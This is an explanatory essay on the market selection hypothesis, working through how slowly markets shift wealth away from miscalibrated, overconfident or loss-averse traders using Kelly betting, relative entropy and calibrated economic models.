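# How slowly markets eliminate badly calibrated and overleveraged traders

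## How wealth moves between traders, and how to measure the speed

Market selection is the shift of wealth from traders with worse beliefs or strategies to traders with better ones, through gains and losses alone, without anyone having to learn. A trader who overrates a stock pays too much for it, the seller keeps the difference, and the buyer has less money to bid with the next day. Since about 1950, economists have used this mechanism to defend the assumptions that firms maximize profits and that asset prices reflect correct probabilities, even though most people don't seem to behave that rationally. The market selection hypothesis is that even if most participants are confused, the confused ones lose their money, and the people who still have money act as if they were rational.

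The idea that markets eliminate bad traders began as an argument about firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms facing uncertainty cannot deliberately maximize profits, because every action has a spread of possible outcomes, but that the economy still sorts them by results: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." Performance relative to actual competitors is what counts, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument in 1953. He held that a business that behaves like a profit maximizer, for whatever reason, prospers and expands, while one that does not loses resources unless outsiders keep it going.

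Paul Cootner carried the idea over to asset markets in 1964. Forecasters who are consistently better than average, in the passage that Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote, "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so pull the price towards the true value. Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, argued that sophisticated traders will sell a stock that has run above its value, and that enough of them can stop a bubble from forming at all. Fama's argument is mostly about what well-informed traders do with money they already have, and only by implication about how they came to have it. (Friedman often gets the credit for the asset-market version too, wrongly according to Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*.)

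None of these passages gives a time for the process. Fama touches on the problem when he defines a superior analyst as one whose gains consistently beat the market's over many periods, because in any short span some people do much better than the market by luck. Alchian borrowed a more extreme illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. No player has any skill, so a long run of success is weak evidence of skill. By the same reasoning, where differences in skill are small, finding bad traders in a market after many decades is weak evidence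 that selection has failed.

Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that economists who base their belief in profit maximization on natural selection should model the selection itself. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys models that do this for traders. In the simplest one, wealth moves between traders only through gains and losses. The model leaves out imitation and advice, partly because people in developed financial markets may trade much faster than they learn from one another.

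### Vanishing in the limit, and the years before it

A trader's wealth share is the fraction of all traders' wealth that the trader holds. Relative wealth is one trader's wealth divided by another's. In Blume and Easley's terms, a trader vanishes if their consumption tends to zero as time goes to infinity, and survives otherwise. The same terms apply to wealth shares. Blume and Easley's theorem covers an economy with a fixed set of traders, bounded total resources and a security for every possible outcome. If all the traders are equally patient, any trader whose beliefs are further from the truth than another's vanishes with probability one.

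A coin example shows why. Suppose heads comes up half the time, but one trader believes the chance is 0.55. That trader is certain that heads will make up 55 per cent of an endless run of tosses, and gives probability zero to every run that settles at 50 per cent. Blume and Easley explain that, in general, such a trader will willingly give up all consumption in the runs that seem impossible in exchange for more in the runs that seem possible. Here, the trader gives up consumption in the runs that settle at 50 per cent, which are the ones that actually happen.

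The same reasoning holds whether the trader believes 0.55, 0.90 or 0.5001, so it doesn't show how quickly the trader loses wealth relative to others. The growth gap measures that speed. It is the difference between two traders' long-run average growth rates of log wealth, per year or per bet. Logarithms are the natural scale because gains and losses multiply. If the gap is g, the slower-growing trader's relative wealth typically shrinks in proportion to e^(−gt) after t years or bets. Its halving time is 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. In the simple coin market worked out below, both the trader who believes 0.90 and the one who believes 0.5001 eventually lose nearly all their relative wealth, but the first loses half of it in under two bets and the second takes about 35 million.

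A result in the Blume and Easley survey shows that a trader can vanish even when the long-run gap in growth rates is zero. Suppose all traders eventually learn the true probabilities by Bayesian methods, but some have more unknown parameters to estimate. Those traders learn more slowly and vanish, but their relative wealth falls only as a power of time. With one extra parameter, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the time elapsed. There is no fixed halving time, since relative wealth halves between periods 100 and 400 and then takes until period 1,600 to halve again.

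### Why wealth follows Bayes' rule

The model that gives exact rates can be solved by hand. In each period the outcome is heads or tails. One security pays a dollar after heads and another pays a dollar after tails. Each trader consumes the same fraction of wealth and invests the rest, so differences in saving or patience don't affect the rates. Each has logarithmic utility, which means that doubling a trader's wealth is worth the same at any level of wealth.

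A trader of this kind who believes that heads has probability b must choose the fraction a of savings to put on heads. If the price of the heads security is h, the savings grow by a factor a/h after heads and (1 − a)/(1 − h) after tails. Expected log wealth therefore depends on a through

b ln(a) + (1 − b) ln(1 − a)

and the prices drop out, since the logarithm turns each division into a separate term that the trader cannot influence. The expression is largest at a = b. The trader puts 55 per cent of savings on heads if the believed chance is 0.55, whatever the odds on offer. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a paper on competition between learning rules, uses the gamblers' phrase for this: betting one's beliefs.

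Now suppose two traders invest 100 dollars each. The accurate trader puts 50 on heads and 50 on tails, and the optimist about heads puts 55 on heads and 45 on tails. Those who bet on the winning side split the money staked on the losing side in proportion to their stakes. The price of the heads security is 0.525, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. If heads comes up, the accurate trader has 50/0.525, or 95.24 dollars, and the optimist has 104.76. If tails comes up, the accurate trader has 105.26 and the optimist has 94.74.

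A statistician with no money at stake might think it equally likely that the coin's chance of heads is 0.50 or 0.55. After each toss, the statistician applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the chance of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the total is one. If the first toss is heads, the 0.55 hypothesis has probability 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.525, or 52.4 per cent, which is also the optimist's share of the 200 dollars. If it is tails, both are 47.4 per cent. Each further toss multiplies the ratio of the traders' wealth and the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities by the same number, 0.55/0.50 after heads and 0.45/0.50 after tails. Blume and Easley conclude that the market as a whole is a Bayesian learner. Wealth shares take the place of probabilities, and the price is the forecast that a statistician with those probabilities would make.

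The equivalence is older than its use in economics. In *The Reality Game*, Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd (2009) trace the framework to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling and Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas's work on information theory, and complain that the economists overlooked both. They model a racetrack betting pool in which players with fixed strategies bet everything they have each round. The equivalence also holds without money. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) derives the same formula for lineages that each settle a recurring trade-off by a fixed fraction and grow or shrink according to the results.

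If nobody in the market holds the correct belief, this kind of selection moves wealth to the trader whose belief is closest to it, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken probability. Alchian made the same point about a race, which the fastest runner wins even if every runner loafs.

### The growth gap as relative entropy

"Closest" has an exact meaning here. Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler distance, measures how badly a believed set of probabilities fits the true one. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed probability; then average these over the outcomes, weighting by the true probabilities. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and a trader who believes b, it is

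p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

The expression above is zero when the trader's belief is correct and positive otherwise. It is also the gap in average growth rate between that trader and one with correct beliefs. The logarithm of the first trader's wealth relative to the second's changes by ln(b/p) after heads and by ln((1 − b)/(1 − p)) after tails, so its average change per toss is minus that expression.

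With p = 0.50 and b = 0.55, heads multiplies the optimist's relative wealth by 1.10 and tails multiplies it by 0.90. One of each multiplies it by 0.99, a loss of one per cent over two tosses. The growth gap is 0.00503 per bet, so the halving time is 0.693/0.00503, or about 138 bets. That takes 138 years at one bet a year, which is longer than most firms have existed, but only a little over half a year at one bet per trading day.

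If neither trader is right, the gap is the difference between their relative entropies. Suppose the 0.55 trader faces one who believes 0.60 instead of the accurate trader. The 0.60 belief has a relative entropy of 0.0204, so the 0.60 trader falls behind at a rate of 0.0154 per bet, with a halving time of about 45 bets. The 0.55 trader ends up with nearly all the wealth, even though its share would have shrunk toward zero against an accurate trader.

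The optimist's wealth relative to an accurate trader typically shrinks, but its expected value never falls, because the average of 1.10 and 0.90 is exactly 1. A few very lucky histories keep the average up while the median sinks towards zero. The halving time describes the median history, and actual halving times vary widely around it with luck.

### Returns that vary continuously

Stocks do not pay off like coins, but the arithmetic carries over. Suppose a stock returns on average m per year more than a safe asset, with volatility s, the standard deviation of its yearly return. A trader who keeps a fraction f of wealth in the stock, adjusting the holding as prices move, has log wealth that grows on average at

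safe rate + f·m − ½·f²·s²

The subtracted term is the cost of compounding through ups and downs, the same cost that turns a 10 per cent gain and a 10 per cent loss into a net loss of one per cent. Growth is highest at f = m/s². That holding is the growth-optimal portfolio, or Kelly portfolio, and a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs chooses it. One who overestimates the average return by d chooses (m + d)/s² instead. Put both holdings into the formula, subtract, and everything cancels except

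growth gap = ½·(d/s)²

The belief error, d/s, is the amount by which a trader misjudges the average return, divided by volatility. The growth gap is half the square of the belief error, so underestimating by d reduces growth as much as overestimating by d. The stock's price affects m and therefore both traders' holdings, but not the difference between them, so the price does not appear in the result. The same rule approximately holds for the coin. A single toss has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a misjudgment of 0.05 is a belief error of 0.1, and the rule gives a growth gap of 0.005.

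A trader who misjudges a stock's average return by 1 percentage point, at a volatility of 15 per cent, has a belief error of 0.067. The growth gap is about 0.0022 a year and the halving time is about 312 years. Tripling the misjudgment to 3 points raises the belief error to 0.2 and the gap to 0.02 a year, which makes selection nine times as fast and cuts the halving time to about 35 years.

The loss of growth rises with the square of the mistake because a trader who is wrong by twice as much buys twice as many extra shares, and each of those shares reduces growth by twice as much on average. At the growth-optimal holding, the last dollar put into the stock adds as much to average return as it takes away through compounding losses. A slightly excessive position therefore barely reduces growth, but each further dollar reduces it more than the one before. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity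 and Wealth Inequality* (2020) shows the same thing by expanding the logarithm of a trader's growth into the proportional gain minus half its square. When market odds equal the true odds, gains and losses on a mistaken bet cancel on average, leaving only the squared term, which is always a loss.

Suppose a stock's true average return is 2.25 percentage points a year above the safe rate and its volatility is 15 per cent. The growth-optimal trader then puts all their wealth into it. A trader who thinks the excess return is 3.25 points borrows 44 cents for every dollar owned and puts that into the stock too. This trader might not notice the mistake, because their average return is a full percentage point a year higher than the accurate trader's, while their log wealth grows only about a fifth of a point a year more slowly. Blume and Easley criticise inferring survival from high expected returns,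 because survival depends on the expected growth of log wealth.

The times are so long because, by the tie to Bayes' rule, relative wealth moves exactly as fast as the evidence between the two beliefs builds up. A statistician who watches a stock with 15 per cent volatility needs 225 years of returns to bring the standard error of the average down to 1 percentage point. A market that shifts wealth only through bets on that stock is limited to the same evidence. Trading more often does not help. Cutting the year into 252 trading days divides the misjudged return by 252 but the volatility only by the square root of 252, so the gap per day is 1/252 of the gap per year, and the halving time stays at 312 years. The daily coin was fast because every toss was a new event that the trader misjudged by the full 0.05. Many separate misjudged bets at once would move wealth faster for the same reason.

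These results assume logarithmic utility. More cautious traders hold less than the growth-optimal portfolio even when their beliefs are correct, so overoptimism may move them closer to it. In the example above, a trader with a risk aversion of 2 (logarithmic utility corresponds to 1) and correct beliefs would keep half their wealth in the stock, while one who overestimated the return by a percentage point would keep 72 per cent. If both faced the same prices and saved at the same rate, the overoptimistic trader's wealth would grow faster. If their saving rates differed, either trader's wealth could grow faster.

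### From relative wealth to wealth share

Halving times refer to relative wealth, but people who ask whether bad traders have left a market usually have wealth shares in mind, and a share takes longer to halve. Suppose two groups start with half of all wealth each, so that the worse group's relative wealth is 1. After one halving time, it holds one dollar for every two the other group holds, and its share is a third. For its share to fall to a quarter, it must hold one dollar for every three, so its relative wealth has to fall to a third, which takes 1.58 halving times.

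| Misjudged average return, at 15% volatility | Belief error | Growth gap per year | Halving time of relative wealth | Time for a wealth share to fall from 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.067 | 0.0022 | 312 years | 494 years |
| 2 points | 0.133 | 0.0089 | 78 years | 124 years |
| 3 points | 0.200 | 0.0200 | 35 years | 55 years |
| 5 points | 0.333 | 0.0556 | 12 years | 20 years |

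The difference between relative wealth and share of total wealth matters most while the mistaken group is large. After one halving time, a group that started with 90 per cent of the wealth still has 82 per cent, while one that started with 10 per cent has 5.3 per cent, close to half its original share. For a group to fall from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, its relative wealth must shrink by a factor of 81, which takes a little over six halving times. This is about 220 years if the group misjudges the stock's return by 3 percentage points, and nearly 2,000 years if it misjudges the return by 1 point.

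## Three calibrated economies with one stock: what is left after a century

The halving times so far were calculated for a hypothetical stock and investors with logarithmic utility. To get a time for a whole economy, economists calibrate a model by choosing parameters that reproduce measured features of a real economy, then calculate what happens to the traders in it. For example, Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* starts from twentieth-century records in which consumption grew by an average of 1.84 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 3.79 per cent. Its model economy therefore grows by 5.8 per cent in a good year and shrinks by 1.9 per cent in a bad one, with equal odds. Calibration sets the average and variability of growth, but the modeller usually chooses the size of the traders' mistakes, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

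In three models of this kind, the market takes a century or more to eliminate investors at a disadvantage. In each model, investors live forever and trade a stock that pays out the economy's entire output. The disadvantaged investors misjudge the economy's growth, overreact to news, or have correct beliefs but are unusually averse to losses.

### Why mistaken investors vanish in a growing economy

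The models build on Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem. Alvaro Sandroni had proved a version of it in 2000. The theorem requires bounded total output, equally patient traders and a complete market, meaning one where traders can bet on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail when some of those bets are unavailable, because which beliefs survive then depends partly on which securities are traded.

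An economy that grows for ever has no bound on its output, so the theorem does not cover it. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, show that a ceiling on risk aversion can replace the bound on output. Their reasoning starts from marginal utility, which is how much a little extra consumption is worth to someone. Traders in a complete market keep exchanging claims until their marginal utilities in each outcome are in inverse proportion to the probabilities they gave that outcome. Write u′(c) for marginal utility at consumption c, and q for the probability that a trader gave in advance to everything that has happened so far. Then for traders 1 and 2

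u′(c₁)/u′(c₂) = constant × q₂/q₁

If trader 1 is mistaken and trader 2 is accurate, evidence accumulates against trader 1, so q₁/q₂ falls toward zero. Trader 1's marginal utility therefore rises without limit relative to trader 2's.

Risk aversion determines how much consumption must shift between the traders to produce this difference in marginal utility. At a risk aversion of 3, consuming 1 per cent less raises marginal utility by about 3 per cent. If risk aversion has an upper limit, an unlimited difference in marginal utility requires an unlimited ratio of consumption, so the mistaken trader's share falls toward zero even if the economy grows. If risk aversion rises without limit as people get richer, two traders can disagree more and more and still end up with equal shares of consumption.

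Economists usually assume that risk aversion stays the same at every level of consumption. Kogan and colleagues call this a "knife-edge case" because utility functions arbitrarily close to it can change the result about who survives in the limit. Their objection matters much less over a hundred years, because a utility function very close to constant risk aversion gives almost the same division of consumption over that period.

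### Investors who misjudge the economy's growth

In Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, some investors are permanently wrong about the economy's average growth rate and trade with others who know it. Yan assigns each investor a survival index, which depends on the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience and their risk aversion, and proves that only the investor with the lowest index survives. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, describes the index as including the squared forecast error and the discount rate, with risk aversion entering through the economy's growth. For investors with constant risk aversion, the condition on marginal utilities gives

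discount rate + ½·(belief error)² + risk aversion × average growth of log output

All three terms are rates per year, so an advantage in one can make up for a handicap in another.

The discount rate measures impatience. An investor with a discount rate of 3 per cent values consumption a year from now about 3 per cent less than consumption today. This investor spends more of their wealth early than someone whose rate is 2 per cent, and so has less left to grow.

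The belief error here is the misjudgment of output growth divided by the volatility of output. Half the square of this error is the growth gap for logarithmic utility.

High risk aversion hurts an investor's chances of survival because the economy grows. In these models, one number measures both how much people dislike gambles and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. People who dislike unevenness and expect to be richer later want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) extends Yan's model to investors who learn, and likewise finds that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy, other things being equal.

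The index also gives a speed. If an investor's index is higher than the survivor's, their share of consumption eventually shrinks at a yearly rate equal to the difference between the two indexes divided by their own risk aversion. When investors differ only in their beliefs, the gap between the growth rates of their consumption is therefore

½·(belief error)² / risk aversion

which is also the rate that Majumdar proves for an economy with one accurate and one mistaken investor.

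Suppose output has a volatility of 3.3 per cent a year and one group of investors overestimates its growth by half a percentage point. The belief error is 0.5 divided by 3.3, or 0.15, and half its square is 0.0115. With logarithmic utility, this is the yearly rate at which the group's consumption falls relative to that of accurate investors, so relative consumption would halve in about 60 years. With a risk aversion of 3, the rate is a third as high, at 0.0038, and halving takes about 180 years.

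The slowdown follows from the condition on marginal utilities. Once the growth record is eight times less likely under the mistaken belief than under the true one, the mistaken group's marginal utility has risen eightfold relative to the accurate group's. With logarithmic utility, this means the mistaken group's relative consumption has fallen to an eighth of its starting level. With a risk aversion of 3, it has only halved, because halving consumption multiplies marginal utility by 2³, or eight. More cautious investors stake less on their opinions, so they lose less when those opinions are wrong.

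If the mistaken group starts with half of all consumption, it typically still has about 40 per cent after a century. Its share takes nearly 290 years to fall to a quarter. In the abstract, Yan calls the process in the calibrated economies "excessively slow", and Easley and Yang summarise Yan as finding that a mistaken investor takes hundreds of years to lose half their wealth share.

These times depend on the assumed error being small. If investors overestimated growth by 1.5 points instead of half a point, the halving time would fall to about 20 years, but it is harder to believe that anyone would keep making so large an error. With a volatility of 3.3 per cent, about 20 years of records would put an error of 1.5 points two standard errors from the truth, while an error of half a point would take about 175 years. Investors who examined the records would therefore tend to correct the errors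 that cost them the most, and those that lasted would be the small ones that markets take centuries to penalize.

### Investors who overreact to a signal

Yan's mistaken investors always err in the same direction. Majumdar shows that survival depends on the running total of squared errors, so their direction makes no difference. Later pessimism adds to the total instead of offsetting earlier optimism. If the errors fade quickly enough for the total to stay finite, the investor keeps a positive share of consumption for ever.

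*Equilibrium Portfolio Strategies in the Presence of Sentiment Risk and Excess Volatility* (Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal, 2007) studies investors who swing between optimism and pessimism. In its model economy, the expected growth rate of output drifts around 1.5 per cent a year, often straying several percentage points from it. Investors cannot observe this rate, so they estimate it from output, which has a volatility of 13 per cent. They all also see a public signal that is pure noise.

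One group of investors knows that the signal is worthless. The other group, labelled overconfident, is convinced that the signal moves with the growth rate, with a correlation of 0.95 in the main calibration. These investors raise their growth forecast after a good reading and cut it after a bad one. Later output pulls their forecast back towards the accurate group's, but new readings keep pushing it away. Prices swing with each revision, so stocks are more volatile than if everyone ignored the signal.

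The accurate investors can profit by trading against these swings, but they can't tell when a swing will end. If the overconfident group is too optimistic today, another good reading tomorrow may make it even more optimistic, and anyone who has bet on lower prices loses money in the meantime. Dumas and colleagues find that accurate investors therefore hold a smaller share of the stock than of total wealth, unless they are very optimistic about growth themselves.

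The two groups both have a risk aversion of 3 and begin with the same forecast and half of consumption each. The comparison uses consumption rather than wealth because, with these preferences, an investor's consumption share captures both their welfare and their influence on prices. After 100 years, the overconfident group's expected share has fallen from 50 to about 20 per cent.

Dumas and colleagues plot the decline for assumed correlations of 0.95 and 0.50 without saying which curve the 20 per cent belongs to, but their parameters imply that it is the curve for 0.95, the stronger overconfidence. With that correlation, the two groups' forecasts of growth typically differ by about 4.7 percentage points. Dividing this by the volatility of output gives a belief error of about 0.37, and at a risk aversion of 3 the halving time is about 31 years. In a typical history, the overconfident group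 would be down to about a tenth of consumption after a century. The expected share is higher because it includes a few histories in which the group was very lucky. With a correlation of 0.50, the forecasts typically differ by only 2 points, the halving time is about 170 years, and the group would still have about 40 per cent after a century.

Even a disagreement about growth as large as 4.7 percentage points takes decades to halve the group's relative consumption, in large part because output is so noisy. Dumas and colleagues chose a volatility of 13 per cent, similar to an earlier estimate by Michael Brennan and Yihong Xia, while the consumption records that Easley and Yang use have a volatility under 4 per cent. If output were steadier, the same mistake would reduce overconfident investors' relative consumption faster.

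The extra volatility in stock prices lasts about as long as the investors who cause it, because it rises almost in proportion to their consumption share. Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal (2005) concluded in an earlier version of the work, *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?*, that rational investors can do little to eliminate this volatility "except in the very long run".

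The overconfident investors never learn that the signal is worthless. Dumas and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the losses are too gradual for the investors to notice easily. This defence is more convincing for mildly overconfident investors than for those who typically lose half their relative consumption within a working lifetime.

Muraviev allows the signal to contain some real information, which makes the winner less obvious. An investor who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise can survive while one who greatly overrates it vanishes. Even an investor who thinks the signal points the wrong way can sometimes outlast one who trusts it too much. Selection favors the investor whose forecasts are closest to the best available forecast, whether or not they understand the signal.

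### Investors who dread losses

Everyone in Easley and Yang's economy has correct beliefs. The investors differ only in that one group is loss averse. These investors care about consumption, but they also feel pain when their stocks earn less than the safe rate and pleasure when they earn more, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In the main calibration, the pain of losing a dollar is 2.25 times as great as the pleasure of gaining one, a figure Easley and Yang take from experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The other investors, called arbitrageurs, care only about consumption.

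A loss-averse investor weighs a possible loss more than twice as heavily as an equal gain, even on the first dollar of stock. Unless the equity premium (the average return on stocks above the safe rate) is high enough to compensate, the investor buys no stock and lends to the arbitrageurs instead. The arbitrageurs then own the whole stock market, partly with borrowed money, and earn the entire premium.

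Easley and Yang simulated 5,000 histories of this economy, each lasting 1,000 years. The table gives the medians when each group starts with half the wealth and loss aversion has a fairly small weight in the loss-averse group's preferences. It shows the premium as a multiple of what it would be if arbitrageurs owned everything.

| Years | Loss-averse group's wealth share, risk aversion 1 | Equity premium multiple, risk aversion 1 | Loss-averse group's wealth share, risk aversion 3 | Equity premium multiple, risk aversion 3 |
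|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.99 | 50% | 1.73 |
| 50 | 45% | 1.82 | 40% | 1.59 |
| 100 | 41% | 1.68 | 29% | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 1.15 | 0.8% | 1.01 |

After a century, the loss-averse investors still have more than half of their initial share in both cases, but the outcome depends a lot on luck. With a risk aversion of 1, the group holds between 23 and 69 per cent of all wealth after 100 years in the middle 90 per cent of histories, so in many of them its share has grown.

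The loss-averse investors' influence on prices shrinks much faster than their wealth. If they owned all the wealth, they would have to hold the stock, and with a risk aversion of 1 they would require a premium of 0.79 per cent a year. If arbitrageurs owned all the wealth, the premium would be 0.15 per cent. When each group owns half, the premium is only about 0.30 per cent, because the loss-averse investors have left the stock market and their loss aversion no longer sets it.

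Loss-averse investors still raise the premium by staying out of the stock market. When arbitrageurs own half of the wealth, they must bear all of the market's risk. This doubles the risk on each dollar they own, so they demand about twice the premium. As they grow richer, they spread the same risk over more wealth, so the premium falls. After 100 years they own 59 per cent of the wealth, and the premium is 1/0.59, or about 1.7, times its level without loss-averse investors, as in the table.

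The premium can fall much more steeply when loss-averse investors start with most of the wealth and still hold some stock. In one simulation with stronger loss aversion, they begin with 90 per cent of the wealth, and the premium starts at seven times its level without them. After 50 years, the median is 3.4 times that level. A modest loss of wealth makes these investors sell their remaining stock, and the premium drops when they do. In the published version, Easley and Yang (2015) therefore call selection slow for wealth shares but effective for prices.

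Everyone in this economy has correct beliefs, so accuracy gives neither group an advantage. Easley and Yang find that loss-averse investors vanish if their portfolios are further than the arbitrageurs' from the growth-optimal portfolio, which an investor with logarithmic utility would hold. At a risk aversion of 3, arbitrageurs are more cautious than that investor, and loss aversion makes the other group more cautious still. But if gains and losses weigh equally, the pleasure of expected gains leads that group to take more risk. Its median share of wealth then rises from 50 per cent to 52 per cent after a century and 67 per cent after a millennium.

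The decline in the table is slow in large part because the stock pays so little. The wealth of an investor who holds the growth-optimal portfolio grows faster than that of one who holds only the safe asset, by half the square of the stock's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns). At the start of the simulation with a risk aversion of 1, the Sharpe ratio is only about 0.08, so avoiding the stock lowers growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The historical equity premium is about 6 per cent. With volatility of 20 per cent, the Sharpe ratio would be 0.3, and someone who never held stock would fall behind a growth-optimal investor by 4.5 percentage points a year, with a halving time of about 15 years. Easley and Yang report that their main results hold in an extended model that can match the historical premium, but they do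 not publish that model's figures. The slow selection in their main model is therefore weak evidence about how fast people who avoid stocks fall behind in practice.

### How much depends on saving

In all these comparisons, the disadvantaged investors are as patient as everyone else. According to Yan's abstract, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market if investors' preferences differ even slightly. In the example above, overestimating growth by half a point adds 1.15 percentage points to the survival index, so the mistaken investors come to dominate if their discount rate is 1.2 points lower than that of the accurate ones. They also do so if their risk aversion is 2.3 and the accurate investors' is 3, provided log output grows by 1.84 per cent a year.

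Mistaken investors also take a long time to win. If their discount rate is 2 points lower, their index is lower by 0.85 points, and the accurate investors' consumption share halves about every 240 years. When the mistaken investors' advantage in patience almost exactly offsets their error, consumption shares drift for thousands of years with little trend.

Easley and Yang test the effect of saving in two ways. Their model has separate parameters for risk aversion and for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years for a higher return on savings. In the table above, the elasticity is 1 for everyone, so both groups consume 2 per cent of their wealth each year and differ only in their portfolios.

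Lowering everyone's elasticity to 0.5 makes loss-averse investors save more than arbitrageurs, to compensate for expecting less from their investments. This hardly helps them. With a risk aversion of 1, their median share after 100 years is 43 per cent instead of 41. The difference in saving could reach 3.5 percentage points of wealth a year if they owned everything, but it shrinks as they lose wealth.

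The result reverses when loss-averse investors have a sufficiently higher elasticity than arbitrageurs. If arbitrageurs have an elasticity of 0.5, loss-averse investors need only 0.7 to dominate in the long run, because it makes them save almost 2 percentage points more of their wealth each year. Arbitrageurs with an elasticity of 0.8 save so much that loss-averse investors need 1.5 to overtake them.

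A difference in patience has the same effect. Easley and Yang let loss-averse investors value next year's consumption at 98 per cent of this year's, and arbitrageurs at 96 per cent. They gave both groups an elasticity of 1.5, which on its own would make loss-averse investors save less. The loss-averse group still comes to dominate, because the share of its wealth it consumes each year is 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points smaller than the arbitrageurs' share. Its portfolio slows its growth by much less than that, since the medians in the table correspond to falling behind by about 0.4 per cent a year at a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.9 per cent at 3.

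Economists cannot measure patience precisely enough to say which traders would survive in a real market. Easley and Yang cite calibrations in which people value next year's consumption at 89 to 110 per cent of this year's, a range ten times as wide as the difference that determines who survives in their model. Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1.

This does not make mistaken investors likely to win, because they need to be more patient than the accurate ones and nothing in these models links patience to error. If both groups include patient and impatient investors who are otherwise alike, the lowest index belongs to a patient investor with accurate beliefs. But that investor may have started with very little wealth. In the meantime, wealth may move mostly from spenders to savers, and the average accuracy of the people who hold it may barely change.

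### Entry, exit and default

The investors in all three models trade for ever. In a real market, people retire, die or give up, and newcomers bring in money and make mistakes. Even a small inflow can outweigh selection as slow as this. Suppose 2 per cent of wealth passes to newcomers each year, and half of this money goes to people who make the half-point error about growth. With a yearly growth gap of 0.0038, the mistaken group's share would settle at about 45 per cent. Easley and Yang suggest adding overlapping generations to their model for this reason, with new loss-averse investors arriving in each period. Faster exit could also speed up selection, if people who lose money leave long before they have lost all of it.

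Nobody goes bankrupt in these economies either. An investor with constant risk aversion values the last few dollars of consumption so highly that they never risk losing everything, and a complete market lets them choose bets that always leave them with something. A mistaken investor's share shrinks smoothly towards zero but never reaches it.

Allowing bankruptcy can change who is left. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), investors leave the market if their returns fall below a minimum. The rational investors all diversify fully, which gives each the best chance of survival, but they then hold the same portfolio, so a severe enough downturn eliminates them all at once. The irrational investors do not diversify, so each is more likely to fail. But their assets do not all fail together, so some of them survive even the worst downturn.

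## An investor who misjudges many assets: most wealth lost in 25 years

Yan's investors could misjudge only the average growth of the whole economy, but someone who picks stocks can misjudge hundreds of companies at once, which can make selection much faster. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calibrated a model with many assets and found that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of their wealth and consumption in about 25 years. The 20 per cent is presumably proportional, so the investor would expect 8 or 12 per cent from a stock that returns 10 per cent on average.

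An investor who has lost 95 per cent relative to accurate investors has a twentieth of the original relative wealth. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and spreading this over 25 years gives a growth gap of 0.12 a year and a halving time of a little under six years. (If the figure instead describes a wealth share that falls from 50 per cent to 2.5, the gap is nearer 0.15.)

Fedyk and colleagues put the welfare cost at about 40 per cent of the total wealth in the economy. Bets can do this much harm even though they only transfer wealth between investors. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility each own half of all wealth and make a bet that leaves the winner with 90 per cent and the loser with 10. Both accept it because each expects to win. If the true odds are even, each would be just as well off with a guaranteed 30 per cent, because the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3. The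 bet therefore harms them as much as throwing away 40 per cent of all wealth and sharing the rest equally. The match with the calibrated figure is a coincidence.

Beliefs can also affect how much an economy produces. *Distortions and Efficiency in Production Economies with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2022) shows that disagreement can significantly distort total saving. In an economy with production, the mispricing appears mainly in idiosyncratic risk, the part of a company's risk not shared with the rest of the market.

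### Why errors about separate assets add up

Muraviev describes the 2013 model as an extension of Yan's to many assets. The effect of adding assets is easiest to work out for logarithmic utility and stocks whose returns are independent of one another. If a trader keeps a fraction f₁ of wealth in the first stock, f₂ in the second and so on, log wealth grows on average at

safe rate + (f₁·m₁ − ½·f₁²·s₁²) + (f₂·m₂ − ½·f₂²·s₂²) + …

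where m is each stock's average return above the safe rate and s is its volatility. Each bracket repeats the formula for a single stock and contains only that stock's holding. The trader therefore chooses each holding separately and loses growth on each mistake separately. If d is the misjudgment of each stock's return, the gap between this trader and an accurate one is

growth gap = ½·(d₁/s₁)² + ½·(d₂/s₂)² + …

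The errors are squared before they are added, so being too pessimistic about one company does not offset being too optimistic about another.

Bayes' rule gives the same formula, because the two traders' relative wealth depends only on the probabilities they assigned to what happened. For independent stocks, the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Watching 25 independent stocks for a year therefore provides as much evidence as watching one stock for 25 years.

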